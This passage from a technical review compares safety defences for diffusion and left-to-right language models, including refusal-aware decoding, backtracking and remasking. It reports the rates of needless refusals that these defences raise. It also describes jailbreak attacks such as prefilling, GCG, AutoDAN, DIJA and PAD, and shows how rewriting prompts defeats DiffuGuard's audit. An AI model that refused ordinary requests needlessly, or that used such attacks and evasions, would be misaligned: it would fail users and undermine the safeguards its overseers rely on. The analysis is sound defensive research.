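Changing the order alone nearly doubled the target score, with a modest loss of fluency. Dream's score rose even more, from 0.30 at λ = 1 to 0.71 at λ = 0.5, and a second classifier not used in generation confirmed the trend in both models. Random order gave the least fluent text and hardly changed the score, so the gain came from using the classifier to choose which words to commit to first, not merely from departing from the confidence rule.

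Generation took 48.9% longer because, at every step, the classifier has to score one text for each remaining blank, plus the complete version. An answer of 60 tokens requires scoring 1,890 texts, and one of 128 tokens would require 8,384. Aigueperse and colleagues also compared this method with using the extra time to generate more answers and keep the one with the highest score. Given the same amount of time, λ = 0.75 produced more fluent text in all four settings, with a better score in three and an equal score in the fourth.

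The experiments tested sentiment, subjectivity, whether a summary followed from its source, and whether a caption matched its image, but not safety. An engineer could use a harm classifier as the score instead, but the results may not carry over, because a refusal depends on a few words at the start, whereas a review becomes more negative word by word. In the first steps, the classifier would also be scoring text made of guesses. The rescaling always gives some word a contribution of 1, even when no word makes any real difference.

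A harm classifier could instead read the finished answer and block it if it is harmful, which would take less compute and give the classifier more text to judge. Target-aware order would have to improve on this, perhaps by producing a useful, safe answer where blocking produces none. The method works equally well in reverse, and Aigueperse and colleagues warn that it could steer a model towards harmful content.

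### Order or choice of words

RAEC is sometimes hard to distinguish from a method that just makes refusals more likely, because it changes both when the model commits to a token and which token it chooses. An easy-first rule would leave "sorry" blank while its probability was low and wait for more context. RAEC commits to "sorry" early because more context may remove the refusal. Its gain could therefore come from the earlier commitment, from the preference for refusal words, or from both.

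Random order usually delays the opening words, while RAEC makes the sampler commit earlier to a refusal in the opening, yet harmful answers became rarer with both. This strengthens the doubt that earlier commitment is what reduces harm, because if it were, delaying the opening should have increased harm. The studies used different requests and judges, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that what the sampler commits to matters at least as much as when.

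Wang and colleagues ran several variants of RAEC that bear on the question. They used LLaDA on 100 JailbreakBench requests with the DIJA attack:

| Variant | Unsafe answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No RAEC | 8 |
| RAEC with random words instead of refusal words | 9 |
| RAEC with compliance words instead | 12 |
| Simple preference for half of the refusal words | 7 |
| RAEC without the three-step condition | 7 |
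| RAEC | 6 |
| RAEC limited to the first 2 steps | 5 |
| RAEC over the first 16 or 64 steps | 8 |

Committing early to random words didn't help, and committing early to compliance words made things worse, so the benefit depends on which words are chosen. A simple preference for half of the refusal words achieved half of RAEC's gain. The table has no result for a preference for the full list.

These differences are too small to support firm conclusions, and the two-step variant suggests how unreliable they are. RAEC needs three qualifying steps in a row, so with a two-step window it should never intervene. It should then give eight unsafe answers, as the unmodified model did, but it gave five. Either the code differs from the published rule, or the count can vary by three for reasons unrelated to RAEC, a larger change than RAEC's gain of two on this set.

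Wang and colleagues required a refusal word to be among the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 candidates, but they never tested requiring it to be the top one. That stricter condition would separate order from word choice much better, because RAEC could fix only words that the model already preferred and would therefore change only the timing. Their single-token experiment, which reduced harm in the base models at early steps, came close to this because it fixed a refusal word only where the model already preferred it.

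That experiment supports the best counterargument, which is that order matters because timing allows such a light intervention to work. RAEC fixes at most two tokens and leaves the rest of the answer to the model. When Li and colleagues inserted "Sorry" at different steps, it also had more effect the earlier it came. A preference for refusal words that took effect halfway through generation would presumably achieve much less.

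The reply is convincing that early commitments have a strong influence on the output, but it doesn't show that order alone makes a model safer. The word list supplies the knowledge of what counts as a refusal, and early commitment increases its influence. Committing early to "Sure" would increase harm. RAEC therefore fails the test of whether the gain comes from the order itself, and so does target-aware order, which depends on its classifier. A method that fails this test can still be useful, but an engineer should compare it with other uses of the same knowledge, such as a safety reminder or a filter.

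### Needless refusals

Any method that favours refusal words may also make a model refuse harmless requests, and nobody has measured how often RAEC does this. Wang and colleagues tested RAEC's effect on ordinary use with GSM8K and AGNews, a task of sorting news articles by topic. Accuracy fell by at most half a point, but neither task is designed to reveal needless refusals.

There are reasons to expect some increase. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for the refusal mass at the 95th percentile of its values on harmless programming tasks, so about one in twenty of those values exceeded it. The other conditions filter out many of these cases, but a harmless question with alarming words will tend to produce a larger refusal mass than a programming exercise. RAEC could also force an ordinary word on LLaDA's refusal list, such as "but", into the opening of a good answer. When RAEC watched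 the first 64 positions instead of the first eight, accuracy on AGNews dropped from 82.2% to 77.2%.

*Beyond the Prompt* measured needless refusals on XSTest for two of the other methods. The safety reminder raised LLaDA's rate from 12.22% to 20.56%. DiffuGuard raised LLaDA's rate only to 13.33%, but it raised Dream's from 28.33% to 48.98%. The DiffuGuard figures are for the complete defence, so they don't show how much of Dream's increase came from the noisy order and how much from reopening text. Li and colleagues had found no significant problem with harmless requests, but they tested 500 ordinary requests written by other language models.

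The closest evidence on RAEC's approach comes from Gu and colleagues' trigger-token test on left-to-right models. It added few needless refusals in three models but many in Gemma-2-9B.

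## Delaying the decision

RAEC fixes a refusal early because the refusal might otherwise fade, but a system that decides early also decides on little evidence. The alternative is to wait, which a model or its sampler can do in three ways:

- It can fix fewer tokens per step, so that each new token can depend on more of the others.
- It can keep several candidate answers and choose between them once it has some text from each.
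- It can write an assessment of the request and only then begin the answer.

Delaying a decision should help only if it brings new information. If a sampler ran ten steps without settling any part of the output, the network would make the same predictions at the end as at the start, because its input would not have changed. An assessment adds intermediate conclusions to the context, though no new facts, since the model writes it from the same request. Similarly, a model that writes the digits of a sum from right to left doesn't have to work out a long carry all at once.

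### Fixing fewer tokens per step

A smaller budget preserves dependencies between tokens that a sampler loses when it fixes several at once. This should make the text more coherent, but not necessarily safer. In the two-part example, sampling the parts one at a time removed the impossible pairings, but just as many bodies were harmful.

*Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) compares attack success rates at different numbers of denoising steps for four models under one attack. Three of the four had their lowest rate at 32 steps, the fewest tested. For the aligned LLaDA, the rate was 58.5% with 32 steps, 82.0% with 64, 80.0% with 128 and 76.0% with 256. These results do not show the drop in unsafe answers that extra steps should bring if, as He and colleagues argue, denoising gradually filters out unsafe text.

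The rates at 32 steps may be low because answers written in so few steps are too garbled to be harmful. *ParallelBench* tested LLaDA-1.5 on 17 tasks and found that its accuracy fell quickly as the fixed number of tokens written per step grew. The safety figures are also noisy. One model's rate was 62% at 64 steps, 90% at 128 and 60% at 256. The comparison covers only answers under attack, so it is weak evidence about ordinary requests.

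A sampler can use a confidence threshold to fix many tokens per step when the model is sure and few when it isn't. In *ParallelBench*, this kept accuracy high at a much higher average number of tokens per step than fixing the same number every step did. However, a threshold can't delay a mistake the model is confident about, such as LLaDA's wrong digits at the head of a carry chain.

Aigueperse and colleagues let the budget depend on a goal as well. At each step, their sampler takes two measurements of the provisional draft: the classifier's score for the goal, and the average confidence of the three surest predictions. The sampler converts each into a rank between 0 and 1, written ŝ and ĥ, by comparing it with values from the same phase of earlier runs on other prompts. It then sets the budget *u*:

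z = (1 − λ)ŝ + λĥ

*u* = the smallest of 1 + ⌊3z⌋, 3 and the number of blanks left

The brackets mean rounding down, so the sampler fixes one token if z is below 1/3, two if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three otherwise. If the draft scores poorly on the goal (ŝ = 0.2) but the model is confident (ĥ = 0.8), the sampler fixes three tokens when λ = 1, because only confidence counts, and one when λ = 0, because only the goal counts. If the goal were harmlessness, the sampler would fix fewer tokens at a time whenever the draft looked harmful.

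Aigueperse and colleagues compared this with a schedule that drew its budgets at random but took the same number of steps on average. Both ranked positions by confidence, so the classifier could affect only the timing. When LLaDA's image version wrote captions with a target sentiment, the goal-driven budget raised the target score by 0.24 and perplexity by 2.5. When LLaDA wrote summaries and the goal was for the source to support them, the score rose by 0.03 and perplexity again by 2.5. The confidence-driven budget lowered both the score and perplexity. The adaptive budget was not worse on both measures at once in any of the fifteen settings, but this is a weak test, since most results improved one measure and worsened the other.

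Timing can therefore change a text's content even when the average delay is the same. However, none of the goals was safety, and a refusal gives the sampler less opportunity to adjust. A twelve-token refusal takes between four and twelve steps at these budgets, and in the first step the classifier scores a draft that is mostly guesses.

### Keeping several answers open

Beam search improved parsers by keeping several partial parses alive, but it ranked them by the parser's own scores. A safety decoder needs a different signal. The two-part example shows why. Suppose a system draws eight complete answers and returns one of them:

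| How the system chooses | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 40 |
| The most probable answer | 98.3 |
| Any safe answer, using a perfect harm check | 0.07 |

The harmful answer is the most probable one, and the chance that it appears at least once in eight draws is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. The delay is the same in all three cases, but the result depends on what the system does with the extra answers.

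Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found the same pattern in real models. They trained six small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones, had each write eight answers to every harmful request, and compared ways of choosing one. The table shows the average relative change in attack success rate, compared with writing a single answer. DAN is a collection of requests that ask the model to play an unrestricted character.

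| How the answer was chosen | DAN (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | StrongREJECT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5 | −0.3 | +2.6 |
| By perplexity | +26.2 | +31.8 | +8.0 |
| By self-certainty | +46.2 | +75.5 | +87.2 |
| Least similar to the base model | −28.2 | −31.3 | −35.4 |

Perplexity and self-certainty both favour answers that the model wrote confidently. They help in mathematics, where confident answers are more often right, but here they made the output more harmful. The method in the last row compares the activations of the trained model and its base version at the end of each answer, and picks the answer for which they differ most. It is based on the idea that unsafe answers come from tendencies left over from before the safety training. The method also lowered scores on ordinary tasks, by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on a set of general knowledge questions.

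Completing every candidate takes a lot of computation, so other decoders choose between partial answers. *Saffron-1* (2025) describes the main approaches. Rebase, a version of beam search, ranks partial answers with a trained reward model. Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of each one by trying out continuations.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) trains the model itself to associate a special marker with unsafe text. Its decoder, Safe Beam Search, computes the probability that the marker would be the next token after each candidate. It discards the half of the candidates for which this probability is highest, then keeps the most likely of the rest. Because this rule is relative, it discards half of the candidates even when all of them are harmless, and keeps some even when all are dangerous.

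The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, tests how early such a signal can work. SingProbe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations as it writes and scores how unsafe the response is. The team took 500 requests, each with the opening of an answer that annotators had labelled safe, and had the model Ling-3.0-flash continue each opening eight times. The share of unsafe completions rose from about 2% for openings with the lowest scores to 43% for those with the highest. Part of this difference may come from the request rather than the opening, since a model can represent a request as dangerous before it writes anything.

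A second test largely avoids this problem by comparing different continuations of the same openings. The team wrote 24 continuations of 64 tokens for each of 16 openings, scored them, and then completed each one eight times. Discarding a random half of the continuations left about 76% of the completions unsafe. Discarding the highest-scoring half lowered this to 53%, about the lowest possible from discarding any half. Discarding the highest-scoring 90% lowered it to about 22%.

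By simple arithmetic, the half that SingProbe discarded led to unsafe answers about 99% of the time. Those answers were nearly settled after 64 tokens, and some probably already contained harmful text. The probe can therefore stop an unsafe answer before it is complete, but this test doesn't show that it can do so before harmful text appears. The sample may also be unusual. The team had chosen openings from which three to five of eight earlier completions were unsafe, but 76% of the new completions were unsafe. This may be because the 24 continuations had to differ from one another, which would exclude repeated refusals with the same wording.

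In both studies, choosing at random produced no improvement, so the gain came from the signal and not from the delay itself. The delay matters because it provides the information that the signal is based on.

### Assessing the request before replying

*Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, December 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which teaches OpenAI's o-series models the text of safety specifications and trains them to reason about it before answering. Pathmanathan and Huang describe the usual steps. A strong reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes a chain of thought and a reply. A reward model filters the results. The developers then train another model to produce the same reasoning and reply from the request alone, so that it has to recall the policy itself. Reinforcement learning often follows.

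This adds safety training and a delay at the same time, so we can't tell from the improvement over an older model how much the delay contributed. Running the same model with and without reasoning is more informative. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 does this with harmless requests that look suspicious. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model refused.

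| Model | Standard mode | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.15 | 4.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.69 | 5.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Extended thinking reduced needless refusals in every model, and by more than half in Sonnet 4.5. That model tended to treat a long, detailed justification as a sign of deception, and more reasoning could correct this first impression. But the differences between models are larger than the effect of thinking. Opus 4.6 without extended thinking refused far fewer harmless requests than Sonnet 4.5 did with it.

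Reasoning before replying doesn't guarantee a safe answer to a harmful request. Claude Fable 5.1 always thinks before it replies, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt. With the claude.ai system prompt, which includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The model reasoned first in both cases, so the instructions thus removed about nine in ten of the failures. They also raised the rate of needless refusals from 0% to 0.34%.

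In many of the failures, the model refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details, often while discouraging the activity. No early decision would have prevented these failures. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, but they show that a correct decision at the start doesn't determine everything that follows.

### A separate decision field

*ShallowDefend*, a method from October 2026, has the model write two lines before its reply. The first is about the user's real intention and whether helping could cause harm, and the second contains only the decision, "comply" or "refuse". Under shallow alignment, the first words of the reply determine the outcome. This format moves the decision out of the reply and into a separate line that a program can read.

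Ma and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Davis, trained the model on conversations in which a user works towards a harmful request over several turns, mixed with an equal number of harmless ones. They knew in advance which conversations were harmful, so they could base the reward on whether the last decision was right and whether a reply followed. They also tested the instructions on the original model without training, which is the best available evidence of what the assessment achieves by itself. They measured safety as the average over five sets of multi-turn conversations.

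| Model | Version | Safe replies (%) | XSTest prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions only | 66.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions and training | 90.4 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instructions only | 71.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instructions and training | 93.4 | 26.4 |

The instructions alone account for about a fifth of the total gain in Llama and just over half in Qwen. Even these figures don't isolate the effect of delay, because the instructions also tell the model to refuse harmful requests, as a safety reminder would. Without training, a second version of the instructions, which offered a third option of redirecting the user, raised Llama's safety by only 0.6 points.

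Two further experiments kept the training but changed the format. When the model wrote an assessment but no decision, safety fell on every test, and against attacks written by people it fell below the original model's. When the model wrote a decision but no assessment, safety fell far less, and the main drawback was more needless refusals. Most of the protection therefore came from stating a decision, and delaying that decision mainly made it more accurate. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that thinking reduces needless refusals. However, *ShallowDefend* also states that both changes made the model refuse less overall, which is hard to reconcile with the increase in needless refusals.

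To see where training had changed the model, the team measured the KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions at each token, with both following the instructions. In ordinary shallow alignment, the divergence is highest at the first few tokens. In this model, it was spread over the early part of the text, peaked near the point where the decision normally appears, and then faded. The team concludes that training acted on the assessment and the decision.

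This evidence is weaker than it sounds because both versions were predicting the tokens of an ordinary reply from the original model, and that reply contained no assessment or decision. The team marked the decision on the graph at its usual position in other outputs. The curve shows how far into a reply the two versions disagree, but not how they differ while writing an assessment.

Changing the decision gives better evidence. In 104 test conversations, the team replaced the model's assessment and decision with fixed ones and let it write the reply. Forcing "refuse" made every reply from the untrained versions safe. Their replies were much less safe when the decision was forced to "comply", but the trained versions' replies were still far safer than theirs. Training had changed how the model wrote the reply as well as which decision it made.

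Random sampling led to the same conclusion. When the team sampled 1,248 answers to direct harmful requests at various settings, the untrained Llama occasionally switched its decision to "comply", and about two thirds of those replies were harmful. The trained versions almost never switched.

### Whether the answer is settled already

An assessment can't improve a decision that the model has already made. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for such decisions by stopping a model after each sentence of its reasoning and making it answer at once. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change. When the task was to pick one tool from a fixed set, the answer almost never changed. That task may be the closest parallel to refusal, which is also a choice between a few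 options.

Reasoning can affect a model's decision even when its answer stays the same. In the multiple-choice tasks, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option, so a rise in its probability from 51% to 99% would count as no change. A model that samples its answers would choose that option much more often after such a rise.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence that a model's decision can precede and shape its reasoning. A linear probe could predict from the model's activations, before it wrote any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Changing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision instead of correcting it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) applies similar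 probes to cases where a prompt hints at an answer and the model may defend that answer without mentioning the hint.

On problems that require several steps, however, evidence suggests that models are more accurate when they delay the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that in fewer than 5% of the cases where models eventually answered correctly, they could give that answer after the first step. Accuracy was 14% when the model had to stop after two steps, 27% after three and 56% when it completed the whole chain.

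Refusal seems to fall between these cases. In the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the outcome often depended on the chain of thought, but some models, especially Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, refused a number of requests in every run. The decision on those requests may have been fixed from the start, although Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the results would look the same if the reasoning always reached the same conclusion. If the decision was fixed, an assessment helps most with borderline and disguised requests and little with plainly harmful ones.

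### Reasoning that leads to compliance

More reasoning also gives a model more chances to move towards a harmful answer. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' example of two similar openings that led to opposite outcomes, the request was about identity theft. The model refused when its reasoning began by observing that someone was asking it how to commit the crime. It complied when its reasoning began as though the model itself were trying to work out how someone might do it, which turned the request into a problem to solve rather than a request to judge.

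The drop in the refusal signal that Yin and colleagues found at the end of reasoning is another example, though in better-aligned models the signal sometimes rose instead. Anthropic's reviewers saw a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. In long conversations, it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and it was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic exercise.

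Training the model to reason about safety reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Pathmanathan and Huang found that their trained models still gave unsafe answers after apparently competent reasoning. But for many of the requests where a single answer was unsafe, more than half of eight answers to the same request were safe. The outcome still depended partly on chance after the reasoning, so choosing between several answers could help.

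### The cost of waiting

The methods of delay differ greatly in how much extra time or computation they need. Adaptive budgets made generation 8.5% slower than a schedule with the same average number of steps. SingProbe adds less than 0.5% to the time per token, but trying 24 continuations of 64 tokens means generating 1,536 tokens to keep 64. Choosing between eight complete answers requires about eight times as much generation, and the user sees nothing until all of them are finished. *ShallowDefend* adds only two lines to each reply.

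Datta and colleagues cut longer reasoning short once the answer seemed stable, which saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by only 2%. Stopping early could be risky for refusals, even when the model seems certain to refuse. It requires inserting the marker that closes the reasoning, and in poorly aligned models the refusal signal dropped at that marker.

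## Reopening commitments already made

Reordering is meant to prevent early mistakes, while reopening lets the system undo them. A greedy parser cannot detach a word it has attached wrongly, and a standard diffusion sampler cannot change "Sure" once it has filled it in. Reopening lets the sampler turn "Sure" back into a blank.

In the two-part example, 40% of answers had a harmful body. Suppose a perfect check examines each finished answer. If the body is harmful, the sampler reopens part of the answer and redraws it once.

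| Part reopened | Harmful bodies afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Opening only | 40% |
| Body only | 25% |
| Both | 16% |

Redrawing only the opening doesn't reduce harm, because "comply" is the only opening that fits a harmful body. Redrawing both the opening and the body works best because it also removes the text that supported the mistake. If the sampler picked answers to redraw at random instead of using the check, the rate of harmful answers would stay at 40% whichever part it redrew. Reopening text therefore reduces harm only if a signal identifies the harmful answers and the sampler redraws enough of the surrounding text.

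### Remasking during generation

In the standard theory of masked diffusion, a position is either blank or final, so later steps cannot correct a mistake. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that could begin "They sell" or "She sells". A sampler that fixes both words in one step may write "She sell".

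Their sampler, ReMDM, gives every fixed token a probability σ of becoming blank again at each step. To keep generation on schedule, it fills more blanks in return. If a share *a* of the text is fixed now and a share *b* should be fixed after the next step, each blank is filled with probability

(*b* − (1 − σ)*a*) / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.50, *b* = 0.52 and σ = 0.10, the sampler reopens 5% of all positions and fills 7%, for a net gain of 2%. The expected number of blanks at each step is the same as in ordinary sampling, so ReMDM works with existing models without retraining. One version fills positions without reopening any until it reaches a set point. It then repeatedly reopens and refills some of them, keeping the filled share of the text constant, and fills the remaining blanks at the end.

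Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026), in *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, go further and treat the whole of generation as repeated revision. Their method predicts a complete text, blanks a random share *t* of it, and predicts again. It keeps *t* the same until the predicted text stops changing or a limit is reached, then lowers *t*. They prove a bound on how far the distribution of texts is from the data after each round:

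KL(data ‖ new texts) ≤ ρ × KL(data ‖ old texts) + ε

The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as *t* rises, because blanking more text erases more of the old errors. The term ε is the model's prediction error, which usually grows with *t* because the model has less text to work from. If ρ stayed at 0.6 and ε at 0.3, a divergence of 2 would fall to at most 1.5, then 1.2, and level off at 0.75. Lowering *t* reduces ε, so the divergence can then fall below 0.75.

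Without retraining, the method raised accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 19.7% to 93.5%, and on 3-SAT, a logic problem, from 86% to 98.5%. Zhou and colleagues expect the largest gains on tasks like these, where each rule covers only a few positions and the rest of the text often determines what goes in a blank.

These results don't carry over to safety. Random remasking can bring the text closer to what the model learned in training. That would help if the model normally refuses and gave a harmful answer because of a sampling accident, but not if it learned to give harmful answers.

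### Deciding what to reopen

The simplest signal for reopening a token is low confidence. One version of ReMDM stores the probability that each token had when the sampler fixed it, and reopens less probable tokens more often. The preference is mild, since a token fixed at 0.50 is only about 1.6 times as likely to be reopened as one fixed at 0.96. The stored probability also never changes, so an early "Sure" keeps its original value even if later text makes it less probable.

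Other methods, known as revocable decoding, recheck tokens as the text grows. Their main purpose is speed, since a sampler can commit to many tokens at once if it can take some of them back. In the usual cycle, described in *Follow the Latent Roadmap* (2026), the sampler drafts several tokens, then blanks each one in turn while leaving the others in place, and checks whether the model still supports it. Tokens that fail become blanks again. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. Saber looks for tokens whose confidence has dropped, and WINO re-evaluates tokens through a second set of predictions.

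Park and colleagues also show how wrong neighbouring words can distort the check. A model that fills both blanks at once in "The city of _ _ is on the Southern California coast" may write "Los Diego". The check then ranks "San" above "Los" because "Diego" follows, and "Angeles" above "Diego" because "Los" precedes it. The sampler may therefore reopen both words, although changing either one would have been enough.

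One remedy divides filled positions into trusted tokens and candidates, according to confidence. It checks each candidate using only the trusted tokens and the more confident candidates. This applies easy-first order to checking and has the same weakness, because a confident mistake is then used to check less confident tokens.

All of these checks test whether the text fits together, so a fluent, coherent set of dangerous instructions would pass. Clusters of wrong cells in Kim and No's mazes also supported one another. A safety check therefore needs a signal other than coherence.

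Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, compute one for every position. They average a model's activations over harmful answers and over safe ones, and flag a position if its current activation is closer to the harmful average. At flagged positions, their method, SADDER, changes the model's prediction *p* to

*p* + *w* × (*p* − *p*_unsafe)

Here *p*_unsafe is a prediction estimated from a set of unsafe texts, and *w* sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose *p* gives "Sure" a probability of 0.50 and "Sorry" 0.40, while *p*_unsafe gives them 0.90 and 0.05. With *w* = 0.5, "Sure" falls to 0.30 and "Sorry" rises to about 0.58.

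In a masked model, SADDER adjusts only blank positions, so it can't remove a harmful word the sampler has already placed. It can in uniform-state models, a type of diffusion model that starts from random words instead of blanks and can change any word at any step. Yusuf and colleagues count Google's DiffusionGemma among them. Because no word is final until generation ends, findings about early commitments in LLaDA and Dream may apply less strongly to these models.

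### Backtracking in left-to-right models

A left-to-right model can learn to signal that it is starting again, though it can't blank a word in the middle of its text. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, September 2024) added a reset marker to the model's vocabulary for this purpose. When the model writes the marker, the software shows the user only what follows, but the earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer. Remasking, by contrast, removes the mistake from the model's context too.

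In the first of two training stages, the model learned to follow the unsafe beginning of an answer with the marker and a safe reply. The loss excluded the unsafe beginning so that the model would not learn to write it. The second stage, preference training, rewarded resetting out of an unsafe answer and penalised resetting from a safe beginning into an unsafe one. Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its answers to harmful requests after the first stage, and in 49.9% after the second.

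The table compares two versions of Llama-3-8B that were trained similarly, except that only one was trained to backtrack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The adaptive attack searches for text that also suppresses the reset marker.

| Attack | Unsafe, no backtracking (%) | Unsafe, backtracking (%) | Answers with a reset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 1.5 | 49.9 |
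| Prefilling | 85.0 | 2.6 | 98.9 |
| GCG | 62.5 | 16.5 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive | 73.0 | 21.0 | 36.5 |
| AutoDAN | 84.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |

Backtracking worked best against prefilling, which exploits shallow alignment most directly. The AutoDAN results show the method's limit. Only 15.5% of those answers had no reset, yet 37% were unsafe, so at least 21.5% were unsafe even though the model had reset. Recognising a bad start did not always prevent another, because the request that produced it was still in the context. Zhang and colleagues note that a provider could avoid this by showing a fixed refusal after every reset.

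Backtracking also made random sampling safer, reducing unsafe answers from 14.4% to 2.8% at the model's normal temperature. A single answer from the backtracking model was less likely to be unsafe than the safer of two answers from the ordinary model.

On harmful requests, the model reset in half of its answers, although only about one in twenty was unsafe without backtracking, so many resets were unnecessary. This may be because training didn't penalise replacing a safe beginning with another safe answer. Users also waited about a second longer for the first visible word on these requests. On ordinary tasks, the model almost never reset, and its helpfulness score did not fall. One weakness in the evidence is that the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the safety training data and judged the results.

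Discarding a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence is harmful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, published in February 2026, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the type of violation and then give a command to delete the last *x* tokens. The training examples were good answers with a harmful passage inserted, so the correct place to return to was known. Reinforcement learning followed, with a second language model as the critic:

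| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a clean answer | +1 |
| Deletes a real violation and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a real violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |

An answer the model repairs gets the same reward as one that never contained a violation, so the reward gives the model no reason to avoid a violation it can delete later. This is acceptable only if the software holds back enough text for the violation to be deleted before the user reads it.

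On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chats, the trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models gave unsafe answers 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for the originals. In an ablation, Sel and colleagues blocked the delete command, which raised the trained model's rate from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model. Blocking the command only in the middle of the answer raised the rate to 7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the ability to go back and delete text, and some of it came from doing so partway through the answer, which a defence limited to the first few tokens would not allow.

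Even with a critic that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, the rate was only 2% to 4%. Scores on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests were unchanged, but such tests don't measure whether the models delete harmless text on alarming subjects.

### DiffuGuard's audit and repair

DiffuGuard's first stage adds the fading noise to the ranking, and its second stage reopens text that may be unsafe. The second stage targets attacks such as DIJA and PAD, which wrap a harmful request in a template. PAD places headings such as "Step 1:" among the blanks of the answer.

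The audit takes two measurements of the model's activations, each averaged over all positions. The first, **h**_request, comes from the harmful request alone. The second, **h**_attack, comes from the first denoising step with the full template. Li and colleagues call the difference between them the safety divergence:

SD = 1 − cos(**h**_request, **h**_attack)

If SD is at least 0.1, the repair begins once the model has written the first block:

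1. The sampler turns a random 90% of the block's tokens back into blanks.
2. It bans the earlier token at each of these positions by setting its probability to zero.
3. The model fills the blanks again in eight extra steps.

Only the first block is repaired, because later blocks build on it. In the LLaDA tests, the first block was the entire 128-token answer.

The ablation separates the two stages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

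| Model and attack | No defence | Noise only | Repair only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 93.65 | 90.00 | 63.08 | 59.62 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 98.65 | 98.08 | 51.92 | 51.92 |
| Dream, PAD | 99.23 | 98.08 | 34.62 | 34.04 |
| Dream, DIJA | 99.23 | 80.19 | 8.08 | 7.71 |

For LLaDA, adding the repair to the noise accounts for 89% of the total reduction under PAD and 99% under DIJA.

DiffuGuard's headline result combines the method with a safety reminder in the prompt. Together they cut the average unsafe rate from 47.9% to 14.7% across four models and six attacks. DiffuGuard alone cut it to 27.8%, and the reminder alone to about 33%.

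The audit detects less than its name suggests. It takes its second measurement at the first denoising step, before the model has fixed any text, so it detects prompts that change the model's internal state rather than harmful blocks. A plain harmful request has no template, so its divergence is zero whatever the model writes. The defence also needs the request and the template as separate inputs, but a real service receives them together. An attacker can rewrite prompts to lower the divergence. When Li and colleagues had another model do this to PAD prompts, the unsafe rate under the full defence with the reminder rose from 24.42% to 65.58% for LLaDA and from 37.31% to 84.62% for Dream.

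The repair prevents more harmful output when it reopens more of the text. Under PAD, LLaDA's unsafe rate was 88.08% when the repair blanked 75% of the block, 79.23% at 85%, and 30.77% at 95%. The harmful words left in place probably guide the model back to a similar answer, as the harmful body did in the two-part example.

But the repair may also lower the unsafe rate by damaging the text. Reopening 90% of 128 tokens and refilling them in eight steps means committing about 14 tokens per step, compared with two in normal generation. The ban makes this worse because it applies to every reopened token, including commas and articles that were correct. As with random order, the unsafe rate alone can't show whether the model recovered a refusal or produced a ruined answer.

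### Adaptive steering with remasking

Lee and colleagues combine remasking with steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. They observed that signs of harm grow during denoising and that risky tokens tend to persist, so they varied the steering strength with the current state of the text.

At each step, the method averages the activations of the tokens fixed so far and measures how far this average points in a direction associated with harmful requests. The result, *s*, sets a gate between 0 and 1:

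*g* = (*s* − τ)/δ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

For LLaDA, the threshold τ is 7. If δ were 2, a score of 6 would mean no steering, 8 half strength, and 9 or more full strength. The method then adds the steering direction to the activations at the remaining blanks. This direction points from unsafe compliance towards refusal.

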